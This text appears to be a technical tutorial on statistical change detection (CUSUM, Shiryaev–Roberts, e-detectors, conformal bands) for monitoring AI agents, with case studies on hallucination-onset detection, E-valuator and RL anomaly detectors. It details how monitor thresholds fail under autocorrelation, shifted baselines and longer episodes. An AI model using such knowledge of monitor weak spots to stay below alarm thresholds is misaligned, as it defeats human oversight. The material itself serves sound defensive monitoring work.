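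The method outputs a set of probabilities, and the designer still has to decide when to raise an alarm. One possible rule raises an alarm when a change within the last 20 steps is more than 90% probable. Such a rule has no guaranteed ARL, and its threshold needs testing on fault-free episodes. It also reacts to any change in the scores, including an agent's return to normal after a fault. If the fault persists, the method soon learns the faulty behaviour as the current regime, and the probability of a recent change falls again.

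## The least delay a false alarm budget allows, and missed changes

CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts are almost equally fast because both come close to a limit that applies to every detector. Lorden derived it in the 1971 paper that introduced his worst-case delay. As γ grows, every detector with an ARL of at least γ satisfies

worst-case delay ≥ (log γ / D) × (1 + o(1)),

where D is the information per step and o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero. In 1998 Lai proved the same limit for Pollak's measure of delay.

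### Evidence needed over evidence gained

The formula divides log γ, the evidence an alarm requires, by D, which is defined as the average evidence from each score after the change. An alarm requires log γ nats because a sequence of scores with that much evidence is γ times less probable in normal operation than after the change. In γ normal steps there are about γ places where a misleading sequence could begin, so sequences with much less evidence would usually turn up by chance within those steps. A detector that raised an alarm on them would have too short an ARL.

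Veeravalli and Banerjee sketch Lai's proof, which makes this argument precise. For any detector with an ARL of γ, there is a moment when the probability of a false alarm in the next m steps is at most m/γ. Suppose the change comes at that moment and the detector reliably raises an alarm well before log γ / D steps. The evidence is almost certainly still well below log γ, so the scores that triggered the alarm are too common in normal operation. The probability of a false alarm in those m steps would then exceed m/γ, which is a contradiction.

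Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the ARL, making false alarms ten times rarer requires only 2.3 more nats of evidence. In the Gaussian example, where each score after the change adds 0.5 nats on average, that takes about 4.6 more steps. The table shows the average number of steps to an alarm after a rise of 1, calculated with Siegmund's approximation for CUSUM.

| ARL | log γ / D | CUSUM | Single-step rule |
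|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 10.5 | 55 |
| 10,000 | 18.4 | 15.0 | 310 |
| 100,000 | 23.0 | 19.6 | 1,800 |
| 1,000,000 | 27.6 | 24.2 | 11,000 |

Each tenfold increase in the ARL adds a fixed number of steps to CUSUM's detection delay but multiplies the single-step rule's delay by about six. A detector therefore has to accumulate evidence to meet a strict false alarm budget without a long delay.

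Reducing false alarms adds little delay only if each score is informative. If the change raises the mean score by 0.1, each score after it supplies 0.005 nats of information, and a tenfold increase in the average run length to a false alarm (ARL) adds about 460 steps to the delay.

### Where the formula is inaccurate

CUSUM's delay is about 3.4 steps shorter than log γ / D in every row of the table. This doesn't contradict the bound, which only guarantees that the ratio of the two approaches 1 as the ARL grows. Veeravalli and Banerjee give a sharper version that adds a constant to log γ / D, which can be negative, as it is here.

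For small changes the error is much larger. With a rise of 0.1 and an ARL of 1,000 steps, log γ / D is about 1,380 steps, but CUSUM's worst-case delay was only 243 in the earlier numerical results. A timer that always raises an alarm at step 1,000 would also have a shorter delay than this supposed minimum. The formula is a good guide to how delay changes with the ARL and the information per step. Moustakides's theorem is more useful for finding the shortest possible delay at a particular ARL, because it shows that CUSUM's worst-case delay is the exact minimum when the distributions are known.

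### An episode of 10,000 steps

Suppose an agent's episode lasts 10,000 steps and its developer accepts a 1% probability of a false alarm per episode. If the run lengths are geometric, this requires an ARL of about 995,000 steps. At that ARL, the single-step rule (threshold 4.75) takes about 11,400 steps on average to detect a rise of 1, and CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 12) takes about 24. If the change is equally likely to occur at any step of the episode, the single-step rule misses it about 67% of the time and CUSUM about 0.2% of the time.

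Although that average is small, CUSUM misses most changes that come near the end of an episode. If the change comes 15 steps before the end, the 15 changed scores raise the sum by 7.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.9, but an alarm requires a sum of 12. The 15 scores have a 12% chance of adding up to at least 12, and allowing for resets and for sums that reach 12 earlier raises the chance of an alarm to about 15%. CUSUM therefore misses the change about 85% of the time if the sum is at zero when the change comes. In normal operation the sum is often slightly above zero, which lowers the miss rate to about 81%.

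The next table extends the calculation to other change points, using a normal approximation corrected for overshoot. The sum again starts at zero.

| Changed steps before the end | Missed by CUSUM | Missed by the single-step rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 99.9% |
| 15 | 85% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 61% | 99.8% |
| 25 | 38% | 99.8% |
| 30 | 21% | 99.7% |
| 40 | 6% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 1% | 99.6% |

A better rule could not catch most of the late changes. At this ARL, the probability of a false alarm in a given stretch of 15 steps is about 15 in a million. Even if we knew exactly which 15 scores might have changed and only had to decide whether they did, the most powerful test with that false alarm probability would catch the change only 38% of the time, because 15 scores don't contain enough evidence.

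The developer could instead accept more false alarms. Lowering h to about 8.3 would let CUSUM catch half of the changes within 15 steps, but the probability of a false alarm in an episode would rise from 1% to about 32%. A score that responds more strongly to the fault would be better. If the fault raised the mean score by about 1.36 instead of 1, 15 scores after the change would provide the 13.8 nats that the formula requires.

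### Misses exist only with a deadline

In the classical theory there are no missed detections. The change lasts forever and the agent keeps running, so CUSUM eventually raises an alarm with probability one, as it would even if nothing had changed. A change can be missed only if there is a deadline for detecting it.

Sokolov and colleagues distinguish three situations:

- The change is temporary, but a late alarm is still useful. With air pollution or contaminated water, for example, people need to know even after the release has stopped. Minimising the average delay may then be appropriate.
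- An alarm after a certain time is worthless. If a threat has already hit its target, detecting it achieves nothing.
- The change lasts a long time, but the detector has to find it early. A radar system, for example, must start tracking an object within a short interval, although the object may remain in view much longer.

In the second and third situations, the average delay is the wrong thing to minimise. An alarm one step after the deadline is as useless as one a thousand steps after it, but the average treats them very differently. Sokolov and colleagues propose maximising the probability of detection in time. For a change that must be detected within d steps, this is the smallest value, over all change points ν, of

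P_ν(T < ν + d | T ≥ ν).

They combine it with the cap on the false alarm probability in every window of m steps, which replaces the limit on the ARL.

If the designer doesn't know how long a change will last, they have to assign weights to the possible durations. Designing for the worst case wouldn't work, because the shortest possible change, a single altered score, would determine the whole design.

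The best-fitting rule depends on what the designer knows about the duration. Sokolov and colleagues derive three rules by looking for the temporary change that best explains the scores so far:

| Known about the duration | Rule |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Ordinary CUSUM |
| At most M steps | CUSUM recalculated on the latest M scores |
| Exactly M steps | Sum of the latest M log-likelihood ratios |

With Gaussian scores, the last rule is a moving average over M scores. For a change that lasts exactly 15 steps, a 15-score average with an ARL of a million catches just under a quarter of the changes, compared with 15% to 19% for CUSUM. Knowing the duration helps, but 15 scores still provide too little evidence to catch most of these changes at that ARL.

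The usual moving average also can't raise an alarm until it has M scores, so it could miss a short change at the beginning of an episode. Sokolov and colleagues recommend a separate threshold for each of the first M − 1 steps, set to give the same false alarm probability as the full window.

### Detecting the start of a hallucination

Short changes are common in text generated by language models. A model may write several accurate sentences, invent a detail and then return to the facts. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, a June preprint by Itkin (2026), treats the first invented token as a change point. Each token, a word or part of a word, is one step.

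The texts come from RAGTruth, a collection in which human annotators marked the hallucinated passages. The test set has 2,700 generated texts of about 120 tokens each, and 943 of them contain at least one hallucination. Hallucinated passages average about 11 tokens. The detectors receive 33 numbers for each token, including statistics of the text, the probabilities that the generating model gave its tokens, and the results of an automatic check on whether one text supports another.

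Itkin set every detector's threshold for an ARL of 100 tokens and measured the delay to the alarm after the first hallucinated token:

| Detector | Average delay on the onsets it caught | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Boosted decision trees, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network with a threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
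| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

A recurrent network carries information forward from earlier tokens, so its output already combines evidence over time. Itkin calls such a network a learned CUSUM. The recurrent networks caught under a third of the onsets and the decision trees caught 40%, although according to the abstract every detector caught under a third.

The averages in the middle column leave out missed changes. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the text, the averages rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

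Most of the improvement from 30.8 to 11.5 tokens came from better scores for individual tokens. Replacing the linear classifier with decision trees cut the delay by 12.9 tokens, and adding CUSUM to the trees cut it by another 4.5. Switching from the trees to the recurrent network cut it by 1.9 more, which could be chance. Theory predicts such a modest gain from CUSUM when the ARL is this short.

### How much information an imperfect score uses

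Itkin compares these delays with a claimed minimum of 1.3 tokens. The 33 numbers supply an estimated 3.5 nats of information per token, and log(100) / 3.5 is 1.3. To explain why the best detector takes about nine times as long, Itkin calculates how much of that information its score uses.

Let Y be the amount that CUSUM adds at each step, the score minus the reference value, and let ω be the positive number for which exp(ωY) averages exactly 1 in normal operation. If the steps are independent and the threshold h is high, the ARL grows like exp(ωh), and the delay is about h divided by the average of Y after the change. Eliminating h gives

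delay ≈ log(ARL) / I, where I = ω × (average of Y after the change).

Itkin proves that the score's information rate, I, never exceeds D, and that it equals D only if the score is the log-likelihood ratio, up to a scale factor and an added constant.

The formula also explains the cost of a wrong reference value in CUSUM. If the mean of Gaussian scores rises by δ and the reference value is k, then ω = 2k and

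I = 2k(δ − k).

For δ = 1, the best choice is k = 0.5, which gives the full 0.5 nats. With k = 0.25, the rate falls to 0.375 nats, so the delay is about a third longer at high ARLs. With k = 1, the rate is zero, because the sum no longer tends to climb after the change.

For the recurrent network, ω was 0.95 and the average of Y after the onset was 0.82. This gives an information rate of 0.78 nats per token, about 22% of the estimated 3.5. The formula predicts a delay of 5.9 tokens, about half the 11.5 that Itkin measured.

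The formula assumes that steps are independent, which probably accounts for part of the difference. Scores of neighbouring tokens had a correlation of 0.94, so each new score largely repeated the previous one. The standard correction for correlated scores predicts a delay of 126 tokens, which is far too long. Itkin suggests that the correction fails because the detector reacts within about 11 tokens, while the scores stay correlated for about 22.

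Several attempts to raise the information rate had little effect:

- Multiplying the score by a constant changes nothing, because ω shrinks by the same factor as Y grows.
- Reshaping the score to match the observed frequency of hallucinations raised the rate by only 12%.
- Five additional generated answers, used to check whether the model contradicted itself, added an estimated 0.83 nats per token. Detectors trained with this extra information were no faster.
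- Training the network to produce steadier scores on accurate text also reduced the difference between accurate and hallucinated text, so the delay stayed the same.

One reason is that the 33 numbers differ between accurate and hallucinated text more in their spread than in their averages. The difference in averages accounts for only about 0.4 nats. A separate detector that used the changes in spread and correlation caught 6.5 percentage points more onsets than the best one-token classifier, though only on texts from models with openly available weights. So some of the information missing from the network's score is usable.

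### Is 1.3 tokens really the minimum?

The estimate of 3.5 nats assumes that the 33 numbers are independent and normally distributed. Itkin also built a CUSUM on this model, but it took about 41 tokens, longer than the linear classifier. Itkin attributes this to the model being wrong for these data. The model is therefore a weak basis for a claim about the shortest possible delay.

Itkin checked the estimate with a method that doesn't assume normal distributions, which gave 2.8 nats and a minimum of 1.6 tokens, so the normal assumption alone may not matter much. But both estimates treat successive tokens as independent. Some of the 33 numbers are calculated over several tokens, so neighbouring tokens share evidence, and the true information per token is probably lower. The rate of 0.78 nats has the same problem, so both figures in the ratio of 1/4.5 are likely to be too high.

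The formula is also unreliable at an ARL of 100. Suppose the scores are independent and Gaussian, and a changed score supplies exactly 3.5 nats, which corresponds to a rise in the mean of about 2.65 standard deviations. A single-step rule with an ARL of 100 has a threshold of 2.33 standard deviations and catches the change on the first changed score 63% of the time. Its average delay is 0.6 steps, less than half the formula's minimum of 1.3. Itkin advises reading the 1.3 tokens as an order of magnitude but still calls it a "hard floor" in the preprint's conclusion. It is better understood as a rough sign that much faster detection might be possible if the information estimate is right.

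### An ARL of 100 in a text of 120 tokens

An ARL of 100 tokens means about 1.2 false alarms per accurate text, or roughly 2,100 across the 1,757 accurate texts in the test set. If the alarms were spread randomly, about 70% of accurate texts would contain at least one. The share could be lower because the alarms may cluster in some texts, but few users would accept a monitor that interrupts accurate answers this often.

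Frequent false alarms also help explain the low share of onsets caught. If a detector raises its first alarm before the hallucination starts, Itkin counts the onset as missed. When a higher threshold raised the ARL for the recurrent network with CUSUM from 50 to 200 tokens, the share of onsets caught rose from 19% to 32%. A higher threshold can't make the detector more sensitive, so the improvement must come from fewer early false alarms.

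The preprint lacks a useful comparison with a detector that ignores the text. Suppose such a detector raises an alarm at random on 1% of tokens, which gives an ARL of 100, and the hallucination starts after 40 tokens of a 120-token text. The remaining 80 tokens match the preprint's results, in which a detector that caught only 2% of onsets had an average delay of about 80 tokens, including misses.

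The random detector would catch 37% of the onsets with an average delay of about 34 tokens, or about 63 tokens with misses included. These figures are close to those of the linear classifier, and the 63-token delay lies within the reported range of 56 to 66 tokens. The comparison is rough because real onsets vary in position, but it suggests that the linear classifier may be little better than chance, and that including the misses hides most of the difference between a good detector and a random one. The recurrent network's delay of 11 to 13 tokens on the onsets it catches is much shorter than chance would produce, so it does react to hallucinations.

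Even so, its average alarm comes about when an average hallucinated passage ends. A stricter false alarm budget would delay the alarm further. Limiting false alarms to 1% of accurate 120-token texts requires an ARL of about 12,000 tokens. At 0.78 nats per token, the formula gives a delay of 12 tokens, and the delays Itkin measured were about twice as long as the formula predicted. A monitor with this score and budget would miss most hallucinations of average length if it had to raise its alarm before they ended.

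## Setting the threshold when the distributions are unknown

The developer of a new agent rarely knows how its scores are distributed before or after a change. Not knowing the distribution after the change mainly delays detection, while a wrong model of normal operation makes the number of false alarms unpredictable.

### Fitting the change during the episode

The *generalised likelihood ratio* (GLR) replaces the unknown change with the one that fits the scores best. For each possible change point, the detector estimates the new distribution from the scores since then, calculates the log-likelihood ratio for that estimate, and keeps the largest result. If normal scores are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the change raises the mean, the best estimate of the new mean is the average of the n scores since the change point. The log-likelihood ratio is then n × average²/2 nats.

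Of the nine scores traced for CUSUM, the six from step 4 onwards average 1.35, so the GLR gives 5.5 nats, compared with 5.1 for CUSUM, which assumed a rise of 1. But fitting the size of the rise also inflates the evidence from normal scores. A single score of 3 counts as 4.5 nats under the GLR and 2.5 under CUSUM, so the GLR needs a higher threshold for the same average run length (ARL).

The GLR also takes more computation than CUSUM, which stores only one number. Each new score changes the GLR's best fit for every possible starting point, so at step 10,000 the detector has 10,000 fits to compare. It can restrict the search to the latest W steps, but the best W depends on the unknown size of the change. If the mean rises by 0.1, collecting 10 nats of evidence takes about 2,000 steps, so a window of 200 would almost always miss the change.

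A *mixture* avoids the growing computation. The detector runs several Shiryaev–Roberts statistics, each designed for a different change, and compares their weighted average with one threshold. The expected value of this average still grows by 1 per normal step, so a threshold of A still guarantees an ARL of at least A. Using the largest statistic instead of the average would lose this guarantee.

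Combining several statistics makes the delay slightly longer. With ten equally weighted statistics, the one that suits the actual change has to reach at most ten times the threshold, which takes up to 2.3 more nats. For a rise of 1 in the Gaussian example, this adds fewer than five steps.

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) compared these approaches on a simulated stream of zeros and ones in which the share of ones rises from 50% to 60%. All the detectors had a target ARL of 500 steps. CUSUM, which was given the true new share, had a worst average delay of 91 steps, compared with 124 for the GLR, which had to estimate it. Two mixtures, one of CUSUM statistics and one of Shiryaev–Roberts statistics, had delays between these two.

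### E-processes and Ville's inequality

An *e-process* is a non-negative running measure of evidence whose expectation is at most one at every stopping time if there is no change. It is like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one pound and bets that the scores will turn out abnormal. Under normal conditions the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler can't expect to make a profit under any stopping rule. If the developer knows the distribution of scores under normal conditions, the likelihood ratio for a change at the first step is an e-process. If many such distributions are possible, the bets must be fair or unfavourable under all of them.

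*Ville's inequality* states that, without a change, the probability that an e-process ever reaches 1/a is at most a. If the gambler stopped on reaching 1/a and had a probability above a of getting there, their expected wealth on stopping would exceed a × 1/a = 1, which the definition rules out. With an alarm threshold of 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, even if the agent runs forever.

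A single e-process is poor at detecting late changes, for the same reason that CUSUM needs its resets. After 500 normal steps, its value is close to zero, and it has to grow back from there before it can raise an alarm.

An *e-detector* solves this by giving the gambler a new pound at every step. Formally, it is a non-negative process whose expected value when there is no change is, at any stopping time, at most the expected value of that stopping time. The sum of e-processes that start at successive steps is an e-detector, and the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is an example. The argument that guarantees the ARL of Shiryaev–Roberts applies to every e-detector, so a threshold of 1/a guarantees an ARL of at least 1/a steps.

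### An e-detector for scores between 0 and 1

Suppose a monitor gives every step a score x between 0 and 1, and the developer knows only that normal scores average at most m, whatever came before. Shin and colleagues use the factor

L = 1 + λ(x/m − 1),

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the gambler bets. L is never negative, and because normal scores average at most m, it averages at most 1. It can therefore take the place of the likelihood ratio in the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion:

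R(t) = (1 + R(t − 1)) × L(t), with R(0) = 0.

With m = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, the factor is 0.5 + 2.5x. In the next table, the change comes at step 4 and the threshold is 1,000.

| Step | Score | Factor L | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.25 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 3.2 |
| 4 (change) | 0.6 | 2.00 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 2.25 | 21 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 1.50 | 33 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 2.50 | 85 |
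| 8 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 151 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 2.25 | 342 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 2.00 | 687 |
| 11 | 0.7 | 2.25 | 1,547 (alarm) |

The alarm comes seven steps after the change, and the developer didn't have to specify a distribution. A larger λ makes R grow faster on high scores but fall more on low ones. A single score of 0 would erase all the evidence if λ = 1 and roughly halve it if λ = 0.5. Using a mixture over several values of λ makes the choice less important.

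The limit m has to hold for the average score *given the past*, which is stricter than holding for the average over a whole episode. If a harmless tilt keeps a lander's scores around 0.5 for several steps, m must be at least 0.5, even if normal scores average 0.1 over the episode. A high m makes the detector slow, and the detector will almost never detect a change that leaves the average below m.

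Shin and colleagues applied a mixture of 190 such detectors to the winning and losing margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They assumed an average margin of at most −1 point before the change and looked for a rise to more than +1. With a threshold of 1,000 for both versions, the Shiryaev–Roberts version raised its alarm in March 2015, during LeBron James's first season back with the team, and the CUSUM version raised its alarm in February 2016. CUSUM could use a lower threshold, but finding it would require a good model of normal results, which the method is meant to work without.

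### Ever raising a false alarm, or how often

Ville's inequality limits the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm, while an e-detector limits how *often* false alarms occur. The stricter limit can also cover changes at unknown times. The detector gives the e-process that starts at step j an initial weight, such as 1/(j(j + 1)), and these weights add up to 1 over all steps. But the weights shrink as time passes, so late changes need more evidence. For a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm:

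| Change at step | Evidence needed | Steps needed in the Gaussian example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 nats | About 11 |
| 1,000 | 18.4 nats | About 37 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.2 nats | About 64 |

An e-detector with a threshold of 50,000 needs at most about 10.8 nats of evidence to raise an alarm, no matter when the change occurs. It will eventually raise false alarms, but this is usually acceptable for an agent that people can inspect and restart.

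Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proved in August that an e-detector does more than limit the ARL. If b is the threshold and T the alarm time, then

P∞(T ≤ σ) ≤ E∞[σ]/b

for every stopping time σ. For a fixed number of steps t, the probability of a false alarm by step t is at most t/b. A threshold of 50,000 therefore keeps the false alarm probability of a 500-step episode at or below 1%, without assuming that run lengths are geometric.

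Conversely, any alarm rule that satisfies the inequality for every σ is equivalent to thresholding some e-detector at b. The rules with an ARL of at least b form a larger class, and Ramdas shows that they correspond to *weak e-detectors*, which have to meet the limit on their expectation only when they first cross a level.

A small example from the paper shows that the two classes differ. A rule raises an alarm at step 1 with probability one half and otherwise at step 7, so its ARL is 4. An e-detector with a threshold of 4 would have at most a one-quarter probability of a false alarm at step 1. The same limit rules out the detector whose ARL of 10,090 steps came mostly from a few quiet deployments. That detector had an 89% chance of a false alarm within 500 steps, whereas an e-detector with a threshold of 10,090 would have at most a 5% chance.

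Giving up the protection against early false alarms can speed up detection at the start of monitoring. Ramdas describes a single-step rule with an ARL of 100 steps that has a 10% chance of a false alarm at the first step and about 0.9% at each later step. If the mean is already 1 too high when monitoring starts, this rule detects it on the first score 39% of the time, compared with at most 9% for any e-detector with a threshold of 100. But its worst-case delay is 11.5 steps, compared with 10.8 for a rule with a constant threshold. Like CUSUM's head start, this rule might suit an agent that has just returned from repair.

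The theorem does not help design a better rule, because the e-detector that Ramdas constructs for a given rule stays at zero until the alarm and then jumps to b. The inequality also allows false alarms to cluster late. A rule that always raises its alarm at step 1,000 satisfies the inequality for b = 1,000, but it would violate any useful cap on the probability of a false alarm within each window.

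### Using the highest value in each normal episode

A developer with recordings of normal episodes can set the threshold without modeling the scores. The developer runs the detector on each recording with alarms turned off, notes the highest value its statistic reaches, and sets the threshold at a high quantile of these maxima.

Setting the threshold from each episode's maximum works because an episode contains at least one false alarm exactly when its maximum exceeds the threshold. Each episode contributes one number, however many steps it has, so a cluster of false alarms within an episode affects only one maximum. The developer therefore doesn't need the compounding formula or an estimate of how strongly the scores depend on each other. The method works for single scores, moving averages, CUSUM and any other statistic.

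The simplest way to set a threshold for a 1% false alarm rate per episode is to record the detection statistic's maximum in each of 99 normal episodes and use the highest. The maximum from a new normal episode is equally likely to take any rank among the resulting 100, so it has a 1% chance of being the highest (ignoring ties). But this 1% is an average over all the sets of 99 episodes the developer might have recorded. There is a 37% chance (0.99⁹⁹) that all 99 maxima fall below the level that 1% of normal episodes exceed, in which case the threshold is too low and the false alarm rate is above 1%.

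Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, use a threshold that guards against an unlucky set. The developer chooses a false alarm budget α and a permitted risk δ that the threshold fails to meet it. With n normal episodes, even the highest maximum is too low with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, so the method needs

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For a 5% risk of an unlucky set, this gives:

| Per-episode budget | Fewest normal episodes |
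|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With the minimum number of episodes, 299, the threshold has to be the highest of all the maxima. This is usually too cautious, since the false alarm probability then averages only 0.33%. More episodes allow a lower threshold, which shortens the delay. The developer can use the second-highest maximum with 473 episodes and the fifth-highest with 1,000. The fifth-highest raises the average false alarm probability to 0.5%.

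### Thresholds that change during the episode

A constant threshold has to be high enough for the part of a task where normal scores are highest. Suppose normal scores average 1 early in an episode and 3 later, with a standard deviation of 0.5 throughout. A threshold of 5 may suit the later part, but it would miss a fault that raises an early score to 4, which is six standard deviations above the early average.

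A *time-varying conformal band* gives each step its own threshold. It comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that compare a new case with earlier ones by rank, without assuming a particular distribution. One simple way to build a band has three steps:

1. Use one set of normal episodes to estimate the mean μ(t) and standard deviation s(t) of the score at each step t.
2. In each episode of a second set, find the largest value of (x(t) − μ(t))/s(t).
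3. Choose a high quantile q of these maxima, and raise an alarm whenever x(t) exceeds μ(t) + q × s(t).

If q is 4 in the example, the threshold is 3 in the early part and 5 later, so the detector catches the early fault. Since the quantile again comes from whole episodes, the false alarm budget covers the entire episode, not just one step.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses bands of this kind for robots that learn from human demonstrations. The bands require only recordings of successful runs, which is useful because a robot can fail in too many ways to record them all.

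A band based on step numbers works best when episodes follow the same timetable. At step 20, one language model agent may still be reading files while another is already testing its solution, so an average over both would describe neither well. In such cases, the band would have to follow the phase of the task instead of the step number.

### E-valuator: stopping agents that will fail

E-valuator (Sadhuka and colleagues, December 2025, revised May 2026) monitors language model agents whose actions are scored by a verifier, a second model that estimates whether the attempt will succeed. A false alarm is an alarm on an attempt that would have ended in a correct answer. The method treats the whole sequence of scores as coming from one of two distributions, one for successful attempts and one for unsuccessful ones, so it has no change point.

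After each action, the detector calculates a density ratio, which is how much more probable the scores so far are in an unsuccessful attempt than in a successful one. If this ratio were exact, it would be an e-process, and Ville's inequality would give the threshold. In practice, a simple classifier trained on labelled attempts estimates the odds of failure at each step given the scores so far, and dividing these by the overall odds of failure gives an estimate of the ratio. The developer sets the threshold using the highest ratio reached in each of a separate set of successful attempts, so errors in the estimated ratio can't invalidate the false alarm guarantee.

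The tests cover six sets of questions. The last column gives the probability that the verifier scores a successful attempt higher than an unsuccessful one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Dataset | Agent | Verifier | Accuracy of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medicine) | OctoTools | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.70 |
| MATH | Claude Sonnet 4 | Process-reward model | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | Aviary | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.65 |
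| AIME (mathematics) | Claude Sonnet 4 | Process-reward model | 0.62 |
| GSM8k (mathematics) | Aviary | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.60 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | Claude Sonnet 4 | Process-reward model | 0.59 |

E-valuator kept the average share of false alarms within the budget on all six datasets. When Ville's threshold was used with the estimated ratios, in a variant that also randomises the last step, the average exceeded the budget on four of them. The guarantee for e-processes evidently doesn't hold when the ratios contain ordinary estimation errors.

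The results for HotpotQA, with a budget of 40%, show how the methods differ:

| Method | Successful attempts with a false alarm | Unsuccessful attempts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's scores with a fixed cut-off | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratios with Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's scores with an episode-maximum threshold | 12% | 36% |

The last two rows use the same threshold algorithm, but the comparison is uneven because E-valuator used more of the false-alarm budget. If the method in the last row also flagged remaining attempts at random until it reached 31% false alarms, it would catch about 50% of the unsuccessful attempts. E-valuator catches 78%, so the density ratios do help.

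They also led to earlier alarms in most cases. On MATH, with a budget of 30%, unsuccessful attempts ran for 5.5 steps on average before E-valuator stopped them, compared with at least 6.8 for the other methods. Many of these alarms came right after the first action. This suggests that the detector often flags attempts that are unpromising from the start, which is a different task from detecting when a healthy run goes wrong.

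On MATH, stopping attempts early saved only slightly more tokens than skipping questions at random would. It kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy with 84% of the tokens, while randomly skipping 14% of the questions would keep about 86% of the accuracy with about 86% of the tokens. In the best result that Sadhuka and colleagues report, E-valuator kept 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens, a clearer gain over random skipping.

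Budgets of 30% or 40% are also far too high for most monitoring. E-valuator reserves a tenth of its total budget for the risk of an unlucky calibration set. With a total budget of 1%, it would need at least 765 successful attempts to set the threshold. Half of the labelled data goes into estimating the ratios, so the developer would need about 1,500 successful attempts in all.

### When calibration no longer fits

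Thresholds from recorded episodes are reliable only if new normal episodes resemble the recorded ones. Sadhuka and colleagues ensured this by splitting each dataset at random, which a developer can't do with future tasks. When Xu and colleagues' robots started from unfamiliar conditions, such as a crumpled towel next to an unknown object, bands from the normal setting sometimes flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. Thresholds have also failed when developers carried them over from one language model to another.

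CUSUM can give many more false alarms if the mean score during normal behavior is even slightly higher than assumed. With k = 0.5, h = 9 and independent scores, a mean of 0.2 instead of 0 raises the share of 500-step episodes with a false alarm from about 1% to about 19%.

Longer episodes break the guarantee too, because a longer episode is more likely to reach a high maximum. Suppose a threshold gives a 1% false alarm probability over 500 steps, and the agent then starts tasks of 5,000 steps. If the ten stretches of 500 steps are independent and equally noisy, the probability rises to 9.6%. Varying lengths are fine if the recorded episodes vary in the same way. With an e-detector, the developer can multiply the threshold by ten to keep the same limit on the false alarm probability, since that limit is t/b for t steps and a threshold of b.

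Correlation between successive scores, or autocorrelation, does the most damage to thresholds taken from a formula. A simple model shows how. Suppose each normal score occurs twice in a row, while different pairs are independent. The distribution of a single score stays the same, but each pair moves the CUSUM sum twice as far as one score would. The detector therefore behaves like a CUSUM on independent scores with half the threshold, except that each of its steps takes twice as long. The next table shows the approximate ARL for k = 0.5:

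| Threshold h | Independent scores | Each score twice | Each score five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 938 | 140 | 55 |
| 9 | 52,000 | 1,100 | 150 |
| 12 | 1.04 million | 5,100 | 310 |

With h = 9 and each score occurring twice, about 36% of 500-step episodes would have a false alarm instead of 1%, because CUSUM counts the repeated score as new evidence. Repetition has the opposite effect on a single-step rule, nearly doubling its ARL, because a repeated score gives it no new chance to cross the threshold.

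Raising the threshold from 9 to about 16.6 would restore the ARL of 52,000 steps. The developer could get roughly this value from the maxima of whole normal episodes, without estimating the correlation. But if the scores after a change also come in pairs, detecting a rise of 1 would then take about 34 steps instead of 18, because two identical scores contain only as much information as one.

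## Tests on reinforcement learning agents and robots

Like the lander example, many detectors for reinforcement learning agents use a learned model's error in predicting the next state as their score. A rule such as CUSUM adds up the scores, and the detector raises an alarm when the sum crosses a threshold. A weakness in the score, the rule or the threshold can cause late or false alarms, but many tests examine only the score.

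### Adding up prediction errors

In 2021, Danesh and Fern tested the whole chain in seven simulated environments: three small control tasks, including the lander, and four walking or running robots. They introduced eight kinds of anomaly. Four affected the sensors: random noise, a reading stuck at zero, a calibration error and a growing drift. The other four changed the physics, through wind from the left or right, stronger or weaker gravity, or changes to the agent itself, such as its mass or engine power.

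The main detector has five recurrent networks, each of which makes eight predictions of the next state. The score is the average distance between these 40 predictions and the actual state. CUSUM subtracts a reference value of 0.0018 from each score, adds the result to a running total, and raises an alarm when the total reaches 0.01. Starting from a total of zero, scores of 0.0043 would add 0.0025 per step and trigger an alarm on the fourth step, while a single score of 0.0118 would trigger one immediately.

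CUSUM's detection delay, averaged over four kinds of prediction model, was between 4.9 and 7.5 steps, depending on the environment and on whether the sensors or the physics had changed. But CUSUM was also in alarm on 9% to 18% of normal steps. Danesh and Fern call these rates "quite large" for practical use and say they need to fall by orders of magnitude.

The short delays are weak evidence of fast detection because there were so many false alarms. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, CUSUM was in alarm on 18% of normal steps and detected changes after 6.5 to 6.8 steps. A detector that raised alarms at random on 18% of steps would detect a change after 4.6 steps on average. Real false alarms tend to come in clusters, which would make detection by chance slower, but the delays in Cartpole still don't show that CUSUM was reacting to the changes.

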